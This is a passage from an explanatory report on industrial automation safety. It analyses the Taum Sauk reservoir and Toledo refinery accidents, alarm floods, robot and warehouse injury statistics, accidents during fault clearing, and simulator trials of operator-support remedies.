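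Three days after Buncefield, a mountaintop reservoir in Missouri overflowed and collapsed. The Taum Sauk power station used spare electricity, mostly at night, to pump water up to the reservoir, and ran the water back down through turbines when demand was high. Nobody was on site overnight. Operators controlled the pumps from another power station about 120 miles away, on instructions from a dispatcher in St. Louis. Automatic controls stopped the pumps when the water reached a set level.

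Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, investigated the technical causes of the breach for the federal regulator. In 2004, the owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and installed new level sensors, which hung in plastic pipes against the sloping wall. To avoid putting bolts through the new liner, the engineers fastened the pipes only to cables, and the rush of water from the pumps gradually bent the pipes. This pulled the sensors upwards. The sensors measured the weight of the water above them, so their readings became too low.

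Staff found part of the problem. On 27 September 2005, two of them drove up to the reservoir when the controls showed it at its normal full level. From the top of their vehicle, they saw that the water was within four inches of the top of the wall. They dropped one of the three sensors from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. In October, after finding that the pipes had moved, the company lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet. The reason given in an internal message was "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls."

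By December, the error had grown to about four feet, so the correction covered only half of it. At 5:15 on the morning of 14 December, the remote operator stopped the last pump by hand, just before it would have stopped automatically. The reading showed the water more than three feet below the lowest part of the wall, but Hendron and colleagues estimated that it had reached that level at about 5:07. The overflow washed away the rock beneath the wall, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes.

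Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but somebody had raised them to avoid needless stops when waves wet them. This left the upper probe higher than 33 sections of the wall. The company had also changed the program so that the pumps would stop only after both probes had stayed wet for a minute. The water therefore had to run over the wall before the backup could act. Requiring two probes to agree reduces false alarms, but it also lets one badly placed probe disable the protection.

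The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and badly damaged the park. Courthouse News reports that the family of five was injured, nobody died, and Ameren paid $40 million towards the clean-up. Ameren also paid $15 million in a settlement with federal regulators, according to the Southeast Missourian's report on the state's hearings, *Ameren workers nothing unusual before collapse*.

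The dam's design greatly affected how severe the failure was. Pumps also overfilled Cabin Creek, a reservoir of the same type in Colorado, but its dam survived the overflow. That dam was built of clean, well-compacted rock, while the one at Taum Sauk was a steep pile of loosely dumped rock, full of fine material that water could wash out. Neither reservoir had a spillway, a channel that safely carries away excess water. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway able to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the collapse at Taum Sauk.

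The company had also reduced its safety margin. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) found that the company had historically kept the water at least two feet below the lowest part of the wall. The company reduced this to one foot after fitting the liner and the new instruments. Near the top, one pump raised the water by a foot in 15 minutes, so the new margin left little room for error in instruments that the company already had reason to doubt.

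Before the Taum Sauk plant opened, a union asked for operators on site day and night, at a cost of about $80,000 a year, according to *Taum Sauk staffing concerns raised in '63* (Lieb, 2007). State regulators ruled that the plant was not inherently dangerous. The one commissioner who disagreed would have required overnight staff at least until experience showed that the plant could run automatically without danger to the public.

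After the collapse, the company's president, Thomas Voss, doubted that anyone on site could have prevented it, because nobody can see the whole reservoir at once and it was over in about ten minutes. He may be right about the final minutes, especially in the dark. But the error had been growing for months, and two people on top of a vehicle had already found it once. Measuring the gap between the water and the wall every week would probably have been enough to prevent the collapse. Hendron and colleagues included the near absence of visual checks among the root causes.

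Operators running the pumps by hand from 120 miles away would have done no better, since the operator that night stopped the last pump by hand and relied on the same false reading. The accident involved both masking and misplaced trust. The operator had little chance to discover either, but the staff who adjusted the controls had a better chance because they knew the sensors had moved.

### Toledo, 2022

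The accident at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, is different because the most useful piece of automation was missing. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, reported on it in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak forced the refinery to shut down the unit that treated its naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. The tower that separated crude oil kept running, with fewer places to send the naphtha it produced.

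The tower was unstable all day, and its pressure opened emergency relief valves at least 11 times. In the afternoon, managers and engineers decided there was no need to shut it down. They wrote instructions for reducing its heat, but these apparently did not reach the night shift, whose operator had instructions to restore the tower's cooling flows instead.

At 5:41 p.m., a control-room operator saw a drum filling with naphtha and opened a valve to send some of it to a neighbouring gas plant, which was handling only vapour at the time. The naphtha overfilled a tower there, ran through a bypass pipe and entered a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces. That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. Seven minutes later, the control room radioed the operators outside, who began to drain the drum.

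The control-room operators did not find the source of the liquid, so it kept entering the drum faster than the drum could drain. Two employees, who were brothers, opened valves and removed a pipe cover to release the naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed both of them. The CSB estimates the property damage, including loss of use, at about $597 million.

CSB found that the immediate cause was that operators released the naphtha to the ground. The first of the five contributing factors it listed was that the refinery had no effective safeguards to prevent overflows, which led to "over-reliance on human intervention to prevent incidents". The fourth was the alarm flood. CSB first recommended that the refinery install engineered controls against overfilling that do not rely solely on people.

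Engineers could have installed an interlock to close the naphtha valve automatically when the tower was too full. CSB found that the team designing the gas plant in 2016 may have deleted one. According to a note in the project files, automatic closure was good design, but the plant needed only a pressure relief valve. The relief valves protected the tower from bursting but did not stop liquid leaving through the bypass. The furnaces downstream had automatic protection, but it could act only after naphtha had entered the fuel gas pipes.

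Operators had handled nearly the same problem three years earlier, in November 2019. After the whole refinery lost steam pressure, an operator opened the same valve for the same reason, and naphtha reached the same drum. The operators traced the source and closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery investigated but added no engineered safeguard. It also did not explain the event properly to its control-room operators, so the 2019 response did little to prepare anyone for 2022.

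CSB found weaknesses beyond the operators themselves. It found no written procedure for a high level in the fuel gas drum, although a general procedure told staff never to drain material to the ground. The drum had sometimes contained a non-flammable mixture of water and chemicals, so liquid in it was not necessarily alarming. Many operators qualified for the control-room job with little or no experience of handling upsets, and there was no simulator for the crude tower. Of the four accidents, Toledo comes closest to what Bainbridge predicted for newcomers to automated plants.

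A fully manual refinery would probably not have done better. One operator told investigators that almost everything was already in manual control by that evening. Draining the drum was also manual work, and it killed the two people who did it. More operators would have helped, since one person normally staffed that control position. An interlock would also have helped, because it could have closed the valve without anyone knowing where the naphtha was coming from. The Toledo accident fits Norman's complaint about half-capable automation better than a complaint about too much or too little automation.

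### How to measure an alarm flood

An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities that included BP, states that people can analyse and react to no more than about ten in that time. Between 6:50 am and 6:49 pm, the Toledo control position received 3,712 alarms, an average of 52 every ten minutes. Only two of the ten-minute periods between 7 am and 7 pm had fewer than ten alarms.

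Alarms were more frequent than average that evening. After the night shift began, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms in ten minutes. The British-based Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association regards 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset as hard to cope with, and expects operators to stop using the alarm system altogether when there are more than 100.

Most refineries judge their alarm systems by averages over longer periods. A widely used standard from the International Society of Automation recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a refinery could have a seven-hour flood every month, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target.

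| Period in 2022 | Alarms an hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Rating under BP's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% | Target |
| July, during a restart | 31.2 | 13.1% | Challenging |
| August, with a partial shutdown and restart | 15.4 | 3.9% | Improving |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% | Challenging |

If the other 29 days of September had been like January, the month would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour and been in flood 2.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are lower than August's, so on these measures September, when two people died, would have received the middle rating or better. A manager would have to look at single days, or at the worst ten minutes, to see the danger.

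A simple count also treats all alarms alike. An operator may need only one decision to deal with ten alarms from one failed power supply, but ten decisions to deal with ten unrelated alarms. The Toledo system coloured the fuel gas drum's alarm to mark it as high priority, but 55 alarms arrived in the seven minutes or so before anyone acted on it. An operator who could handle one alarm a minute, choosing at random, would have had about a 13 per cent chance of reaching that alarm in that time, so seven minutes was a fairly quick response.

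The alarm flood's contribution to the deaths is harder to judge. An earlier radio call would have sent the outside operators to drain the drum sooner, but naphtha would still have been flowing in. To stop the flow, someone had to connect the rising level with the valve opened at 5:41. CSB thinks operators might have done so with fewer alarms, which is plausible, but the same lack of experience and training could still have prevented it. The flood was also partly a result of the tower being out of control, which would have set off alarms whether or not they impaired anyone's judgement.

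### Readings that disagreed

In all four accidents, information at the plant contradicted the operators' beliefs or could have corrected them. The table shows roughly how long this information was available before the explosion or overflow.

| Accident | What misled people | Evidence against it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | The valve appeared to be open | Liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving | Up to five hours |
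| Buncefield | The tank's level appeared steady | The pipeline was still delivering petrol | Two and a half hours |
| Taum Sauk | The water appeared to be about four feet lower than it was | A pressure gauge at the power station read 4.2 feet higher | Almost 24 hours |
| Toledo | The liquid in the drum could have been a harmless mixture | Two level instruments give different readings when the liquid is naphtha | About half an hour |

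The gauge at Taum Sauk was less precise than the reservoir's sensors and useful only when the pumps and turbines were not running. But on the morning before the collapse, its reading differed from theirs by the same 4.2 feet at two different water levels. The following evening, with both pumps running, the displayed level did not rise for about 12 minutes, when it should have risen about two feet. Hendron and colleagues asked the remote operators whether they had ever seen anything unusual on their graphs, and all but one said no.

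A computer can easily compare two readings. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge software could raise an alarm when a tank's level didn't match its filling data. The Toledo refinery now has an alarm that sounds when the drum's two level instruments give different readings. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the CSB recommended a display that compares the liquid entering a unit with the liquid leaving it, but the Toledo operators did not have one.

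These accidents therefore suggest that designers often leave operators to make comparisons that a person controlling one tank by hand would make without thinking. They are much weaker evidence that automation must hide faults. An extra alarm would only partly solve the problem, since at Toledo it would have been added to 3,712 others. A system that made the comparison and closed a valve automatically would have left the operators less to do.

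### What investigations leave out

An accident happens only when every defence has failed, so investigators always find failed defences. Suppose that a plant has 1,000 dangerous rises in liquid level, automation stops 990 of them, and operators catch nine of the other ten. Investigators study the one that gets through and find that the automation failed and the operators missed it. If operators caught only one of the ten, investigators would have nine accidents to study, each with the same findings. Accident reports alone therefore can't show whether operators usually succeed or fail.

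Successful corrections can be just as informative, but they leave fewer records. The 2019 overflow at Toledo is widely known only because the CSB investigated it after two people died. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes freed the stuck gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and often did not log the fault. In both cases, people made up for failures of the automation. Automation also makes up for disturbances and human error, as when a trip stops a pump that somebody forgot, but nobody has a reason to write a report when a control loop corrects a level, which it may do thousands of times a year.

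Investigators also judge operators' decisions knowing how the accident ended. The evening at first seemed to the Toledo operators like what one of them called a "normal upset", and most upsets end harmlessly. CSB was right that they should have shut the tower down, but a rule to shut down whenever a day looked that bad would also have stopped the refinery on days when nothing serious would have happened. Accident reports do not include the cost of those extra shutdowns.

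The union's request at Taum Sauk also looks wiser in hindsight than it did in 1963, and in 2007 one commissioner called it "prophetic". The annual cost of $80,000 in 1963 was about $500,000 at 2005 prices, so 42 years of overnight staffing would have cost around $21 million. Against the $40 million clean-up alone, the staffing would have paid for itself only if the staff had a better than even chance of preventing the collapse, and the regulators in 1963 did not know there would be one.

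Findings also depend on what investigators are asked to find out. The federal panel had to explain the technical causes of the Taum Sauk failure, and it listed mostly sensors, probes, margins and the missing spillway. Missouri's utility regulators blamed management problems at the company. Both explanations can be true, but a count of causes across many reports would partly reflect the instructions given to investigators.

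Investigators can establish what operators did not know, but they can seldom tell whether automation was the reason, because they cannot compare the operators with the same people trained in a manual plant. Automation may be one reason the Toledo crew lacked experience with upsets, because it had handled the small disturbances from which they could have learned. High staff turnover or poor training could have had the same effect.

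Accident investigations also can't show how often a system fails, because that requires knowing how often it works. Taum Sauk ran for 42 years before the collapse. If the pumps filled the reservoir 300 times a year, it had one disaster in about 12,600 fillings, and few people could stop a pump by hand that many times without a serious mistake. But the company had replaced the level sensors only 13 months before the collapse, and Hendron and colleagues judged the new arrangement inferior to all the earlier ones. Counting only those 13 months, the rate was one disaster in about 325 fillings, and a careful person standing beside the reservoir might well have failed less often.

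## Injury and accident statistics

Injury statistics cover thousands of workplaces and can show whether accidents are becoming rarer or more serious, but only if the counts are divided by a measure of how much work was done. At Taum Sauk, for example, that measure could be the number of times the reservoir was filled.

Whether powered machines appear more dangerous than manual ones can depend on whether injuries are counted per machine or per unit of output. Farmers in nine villages in northern India used fodder cutters of the same design, some turned by hand and others by a motor or tractor. The ILO Encyclopaedia (the International Labour Organization's reference work on health at work) gives 5.1 accidents with more than a minor injury per thousand hand cutters over one year, and 8.6 per thousand powered ones. But if a powered cutter chops more than 1.7 times as much fodder as a hand cutter,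 it causes fewer of these injuries per tonne.

Official statistics usually divide the number of injuries or accidents by the amount of labour. Statistics Finland's *Concepts and definitions* describes one rate per million hours worked and another per employee. The usual US rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. None of these rates accounts for how much the workers produce, which automation changes, as in this invented factory.

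| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 40 |
| Units made a year | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Injuries a year | 5 | 3 |
| Injuries per 100 workers | 5 | 7.5 |
| Injuries per 10,000 units | 5 | 1.5 |

The remaining jobs are more dangerous, although far fewer injuries occur per unit produced. Someone deciding whether to work there needs the injury rate per worker, while someone asking how to make the goods with the least harm needs the rate per unit. *The relation between accidents and output in Swedish industry* used a rate of the second kind, dividing accidents by the value that industry added. It estimated that making the output of 1975 with the technology and accident risks of 1963 would have caused about 50 per cent more accidents.

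A rate of all injuries also says nothing about severity, since a sprained wrist and an amputated hand each count as one.

### Industrial robots and injury rates

*Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used US injury records from 2005 to 2011, covering about 80,000 workplaces a year, mainly larger employers in hazardous industries. The records didn't include how many robots each workplace had, so the researchers estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if 20 per cent of a town's workers made cars in 1990, and carmakers nationally then added ten robots for every 1,000 workers, the town's exposure would rise by two robots per 1,000 workers.

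Robots might have gone to places where injuries were falling anyway. To guard against this, the researchers predicted American adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries, which local conditions in an American town could hardly have influenced. They also found no sign that injuries had fallen between 1996 and 2001 in the places that later gained the most robots.

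An increase of one standard deviation in robots, or 1.34 per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16 per cent. The reduction came from manufacturing, where injuries fell by 1.75 per 100 workers, or 28 per cent. Robots actually increased by only about 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period, which reduced injuries by about 0.33 per 100 workers.

Gihleb and colleagues gave separate results for injuries of different severity, but their categories overlap. Subtracting one from another gives three groups that don't.

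| Result of the injury | Average per 100 workers a year | Change with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 2.15 | +0.13 (+6%, not significant) |
| Lighter duties or a transfer, but no days off | 2.04 | −0.97 (−48%) |
| Neither | 2.95 | −0.33 (−11%) |
| All injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 (−16%) |

Nearly all the benefit was in the less serious injuries. Days-off cases therefore rose from 30 per cent of all injuries to 38 per cent, or to 36 per cent if the small increase in their number was due to chance. The average injury became more serious, although there is no good evidence that the number of serious injuries rose. The same effect appeared in the invented example of the spills.

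The estimate for days-off cases is imprecise, compatible with anything from a 6 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. It may also be unreliable. Gihleb and colleagues cite an argument that employers report these cases inconsistently, and whether an injury counts as a days-off case depends partly on whether the factory has a lighter job to offer the worker. If robots left fewer such jobs, some injuries would have moved into this most serious group without being any worse.

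The study also can't show what happened inside a factory that installed robots, because it measured exposure to robots by area. A workshop with no robots counts as highly exposed if it is in a car-making town.

For Germany, the researchers used a survey that followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016. They measured each person's exposure by the robots in the industry where that person worked in 1994, so that people who later moved to avoid robots would not distort the result. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a 5 per cent lower chance of having a disability (0.3 percentage points) and a 4 per cent lower chance of doing physically heavy work (0.8 percentage points). The survey stopped asking about accidents at work in 1999, so the German result covers long-term health, not injury rates.

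### Deaths and severe injuries involving robots

The US government has no category for deaths involving robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Layne thinks the true number is higher because some descriptions were too short to mention a robot.

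The deaths were spread almost evenly, with nine in each of three five-year periods and seven in the other. Annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, so deaths per robot probably fell. The earliest descriptions were the shortest, so the search probably missed more of the early deaths, and the real fall may have been steeper.

The counts are too small to support many more conclusions. If the underlying risk produced an average of nine deaths every five years, chance alone would often make the count anything from four to 15, so a change in risk of a quarter in either direction could not be detected. Even an exact death rate per robot would not show how many people would have died doing the same work by hand. A proper death rate is available for machines of all kinds. Marsh and Fosbroke's *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines,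 United States, 1992–2010* found that it fell by an average of 2.8 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. Many things besides automation could have caused the fall.

Nonfatal injuries are more common. US employers must report any amputation or hospital admission to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Its recommendations focus on preventing finger amputations, with guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or arm. The reports don't give the number of people working near robots either, so they are more useful for designing guards than for judging whether robots make work safer.

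### The dispute over robotic warehouses

Warehouse data, unlike the factory data, allow a comparison between sites with and without robots in the same company, though warehouses are neither factories nor process plants. Amazon has more than a million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). In many of its warehouses, robots bring shelves of goods to workers, who used to walk to the shelves.

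The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American trade unions, analysed the injury data that Amazon sends to OSHA. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, reports the coalition's finding that in 2019 warehouses with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54 per cent more than those without.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties.

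The two findings disagree less than they seem to, because the unions define "serious" more broadly. According to TechHQ's *Are industrial robots safe alongside humans?*, their definition covers injuries that lead to days off or to restricted (light-duty) work, so it includes many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. If robots cut days-off cases by 40 per cent and raise light-duty cases by 77 per cent, the total rises wherever warehouses without robots have more than about one light-duty case for every two days-off cases. The whole gap of 54 per cent would need about four light-duty cases for every days-off case, so the definitions may not explain all of it.

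Burtch and colleagues attribute the extra minor injuries at least partly to the pace of work. The increase was largest in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. Workers writing online said the job with robots was less physically exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items an hour, with little variety.

Amazon disputes these findings. According to company figures for 2022 reported by GeekWire, sites with robots had a 15 per cent lower rate of all recordable injuries and an 18 per cent lower rate of injuries causing lost time. Since both rates were lower by similar amounts, minor injuries must also have been less common at robotic sites, which contradicts the 77 per cent figure. The sites may have improved by 2022. Amazon's comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the buildings, such as the weight of the goods.

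The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a union report, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. A US Senate investigation reached a similar figure for injuries, and Fortune (2025) quotes Amazon's reply that the investigators had tried to "twist it to support a false narrative". In its response to the Senate's interim report, Amazon objected to the use of 2019 and 2020 figures and to an internal measure that included injuries needing only a Band-Aid. The Nation (2024) reports a further objection, that competitors use different reporting codes. Even if the critics are right, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the robots, because Amazon differs from its competitors in many other ways.

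Burtch and colleagues found that injuries at robotic sites were more frequent and milder, the opposite of "rarer but worse". The factory results also showed the opposite pattern, with light-duty cases falling and days-off cases not. The difference is probably due to what the machines do. A welding robot takes over the job, while a shelf-carrying robot takes over only the walking and leaves a person to reach and lift faster.

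### Accidents while clearing faults

Warehouse workers don't have to take over from failed robots the way control-room operators take over from failed automatic systems, so Swedish research on factories is more relevant to the argument about operators. Backström (1996), in *Accident risk and safety protection in automated production*, defined an automation accident as one in which automatic equipment controlled, or should have controlled, the energy that injured the person. This definition includes a robot arm crushing a worker's hand but excludes a worker slipping on oil beside the robot.

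Backström and Döös (1997), in *Absolute and relative frequencies of automation accidents at different kinds of equipment*, counted automation accidents at 21 plants over two years. These accidents made up about 9 per cent of all reported accidents, and in a year about 3 per cent of the people operating automated equipment had one.

Injuries from automatically controlled movements were also comparatively severe. At one of two vehicle factories studied by the same researchers, the median sick leave after these injuries was four times as long as after injuries from other machine movements. Both kinds of injury were mostly to hands and fingers, but automatic movements tended to cause more amputations, crushed fingers and fractures. The comparison includes only injured people, so it can't show whether the automated machines hurt fewer people.

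According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, most studies have found that between a third and two thirds of automation accidents happened while someone was correcting a production disturbance. In a typical case, a part jams, and the operator reaches in and frees it. The part moves into its proper position, a sensor detects it, and the machine starts with the operator's hand still inside. In a study of 177 automation accidents, 84 per cent involved an unexpected start.

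These shares understate the danger, because people spend only a small part of a shift clearing faults. If clearing faults takes up 5 per cent of an operator's time and accounts for half the accidents, an hour of it is 19 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. With a third of the accidents, it would be about ten times as dangerous, and with two thirds, 38 times.

Toulouse (2002), in *Accident risks in disturbance recovery in an automated batch‐production system*, also concluded that accidents in automated production happen mainly during disturbances, and noted that few researchers had studied them. In Layne's more recent American data, the descriptions of at least 24 of the 41 deaths mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of these specified the task, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

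This supports one part of Bainbridge's argument, that automation leaves people with the dangerous tasks. People stay away from the machine while it runs normally and return when something has gone wrong and its next movement is hard to predict.

The Swedish studies give much less support to the idea that operators get hurt because they are out of practice. Investigators examined technical faults in 28 of the accidents. In 17, the fault had gone unfixed for some time, and only five of the faults were new. These operators were dealing with familiar faults, perhaps so familiar that reaching into the machine had become routine. In another study, someone had switched off or bypassed a safety device in 12 of 75 accidents, often to avoid delaying production.

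The remedy is therefore different too. Reducing jams gives people fewer reasons to put their hands in a machine, and Backström named eliminating machine failures as a key safety measure. In a control system, however, fewer failures give operators less practice at taking over, which was Bainbridge's final irony.

The risk also depends on the task rather than the occupation. In the vehicle factories, operators dealt with most faults and had 15 automation accidents a year per 1,000 people, compared with six for maintenance workers. Studies elsewhere have found maintenance workers more affected, partly because some companies don't allow operators into the machining area.

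### The missing comparison of losses

These studies all counted people who were hurt. None measured what each failure cost the plant and compared that cost across degrees of automation, so they cannot test the claim that automated plants fail more severely.

Injury counts are a poor measure of the cost of failures. *Equipment failures and their contribution to industrial incidents and accidents* examined a pulp and paper company's database of 773 events. Equipment failure contributed to 272 of them, but only 13 of those directly harmed people, so a study of injuries would have missed 95 per cent of the failures. The Buncefield explosion would also look like a small accident if judged only by its injuries.

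The newest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*, show that injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell in 2025 for the third year running. The drop in frequency is good news, but we can't tell from a national total whether automation was responsible. Insurers and companies keep their own records of large losses, and many factories log every unplanned stoppage. These records would help here only if they also described how automated each plant was at the time.

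A researcher with access to the plants' records would first have to make them comparable. An automated line may log every stop of a few seconds, whereas staff on a manual line may write down only the stops that cause trouble. The automated line would then appear to have many minor failures, which would hide any tendency for its failures to be more severe. The researcher would have to apply the same minimum failure size to every plant and include failures that ended in a harmless automatic shutdown.

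Newer plants also tend to be larger and more automated, and a larger plant loses more for each hour it is stopped. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by following the same plants before and after they automate and comparing them with similar plants that haven't yet automated.

A study would need many failures because losses vary so much. Suppose that one failure in six causes a loss more than about seven times the typical one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that automation doubles the typical loss, a researcher would need around 130 failures from each kind of plant. If each automated plant has a failure of the minimum size once in ten years, the researcher would have to follow 130 of them for a decade. Estimating the average loss would take more failures, since a few disasters account for most of the total.

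The number of failures above a fixed cost, such as $1 million, that each plant has per year of operation is a better test than the average loss. If that number goes up after automation, serious failures have become more frequent. If it stays the same, the average loss may have risen only because cheaper failures have disappeared. Days-off injuries in the American factories roughly follow this second pattern.

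Giving each plant a single automation score would have the same problem as ranking the Halden scenarios. It would be safer to record specific features, such as whether software chooses the response to a fault, whether an independent trip can stop the process, and how many operators are on shift.

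## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to limit the harm when automated plants fail. Nearly all the tests were in simulators, so they show how well people or software cope with a failure but seldom how much damage a remedy would prevent.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

The Berlin instructors warned their students to check the diagnostic aid, but 18 of 42 still accepted its wrong diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) tested whether people learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it might. They trained 24 engineering students on the same simulated life-support system and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions.

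The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with an aid that raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the actions to take. All of them were told that the aid could fail. It worked perfectly throughout the practice for half the students, but for the rest it missed two of the ten faults, which the experimenter pointed out in feedback.

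All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted a student as overlooking a silent fault if a reading passed its outer limit before the student responded.

| | Students only warned | Students who had seen failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
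| Overlooked the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |

Seeing failures in training made a large difference to how students handled the first silent fault, but almost none to how they handled the second, because by then the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore taught in the classroom what people would otherwise have learned on the job. In a plant, that could matter a great deal, since the first silent fault might be the one that empties a tank.

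The training did not improve diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to check the aid's advice, and 74 per cent of all students ordered the wrong repair at the end. Most of those who did had skipped at least one relevant reading, but a fifth had opened every reading that would have proved the aid wrong. An earlier experiment at the same laboratory, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, had the opposite result. Students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely between alarms.

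Bahner and colleagues concluded that people trust each function of an aid separately, so training should include a failure of every function. This is practical for an aid with two functions but much harder for a control room with hundreds of loops. Instructors also can't demonstrate failures that nobody has thought of.

The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson would last through five years of using an aid that is always right. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes, which gives some hope, but successes are far more common. The training aid also missed one fault in five, and trainees who expect the same of a much better aid will spend time on unnecessary checks. Plants could repeat the exercise during the refresher training that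 operators already need for their manual skills.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Norman argued in 1989 that automation gives people too little feedback. Engineers who agree call for transparency, meaning displays that show what the automation is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator.

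The first two experiments concerned automation that acts on single components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions. Crews performed better when the display showed what this automation was doing. On a tank site, such a transparent display might indicate, next to a valve, that an interlock is holding it shut. Without that display, an operator could waste minutes trying to open the valve.

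In the third experiment, software carried out procedures and showed what it was doing on separate displays. The benefits did not recur. One possible reason is that a symbol beside the valve can show an interlock's state, whereas operators have to read and think about a procedure system's plan. Separate displays may also draw operators' attention away from the plant. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to software that behaves like an agent.

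Results from elsewhere are also mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a framework that US military researchers developed to display the plans and reasoning of software agents. More information sometimes improved people's performance and trust. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. Experiments meant to test the same thing also used different displays, so a poor result could be due to the idea itself or only to the particular display.

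The word "transparent" causes confusion because human factors researchers use it for automation that people can see into, whereas engineers in some other fields use it for technology that people don't notice. Skraaning and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX software as transparent in the second sense, and cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. An ordinary control loop is often transparent in that sense too. The operators of the fouled reactor noticed nothing because the loop worked so smoothly.

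Another approach is to display the process better instead of explaining the software. Ecological displays show the physical relationships in a plant, such as whether the liquid entering a vessel matches the liquid leaving it, which is roughly the comparison that nobody made at Milford Haven or Buncefield. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested these displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator and found a marked advantage for monitoring (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*).

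A display of the process may also avoid the usual trade-off. In the air traffic experiment that Wickens describes, the display of aircraft heights greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure and slightly improved routine performance. Wickens calls such a remedy a free lunch, but the experiment had no group with a less automated aid, so it can't show whether the display was better than automating less. A display also helps only if people look at it, and at Buncefield the supervisors had the window for Tank 912 hidden behind others.

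### Leaving part of the job to people

The most direct remedy for operators being out of the loop is to keep them involved, for example by letting software diagnose a fault while the operator chooses the response. Wickens points out that this makes failures less damaging but also reduces the benefit of automation when it works.

In the Berlin experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the two less automated aids added about seven seconds at each fault compared with the aid that carried out the actions itself. The less automated aids also gave operators some protection when the aid was no longer available.

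In the three minutes around a customer's change, the simulated chemical process at Idaho National Laboratory was out of range for 16.6 seconds with the intermediate arrangement, in which software acted only with the participant's consent, and for 5.5 seconds with full automation. In the minute after a pump fault, it was out of range for 7.0 seconds with the intermediate arrangement and 16.7 seconds with full automation. Requiring consent therefore added 11.1 seconds out of range per change and removed 9.7 per fault, so it reduced the total only if there were more than about 1.1 faults for every change.

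Few plants are that unreliable. But a second out of range after a fault may do much more damage than a second out of range during a planned change, when staff expect some disturbance. If it were ten times as harmful, one fault for every nine changes would be enough to justify the intermediate arrangement. Before using such results, an owner has to estimate how much damage each kind of disturbance does.

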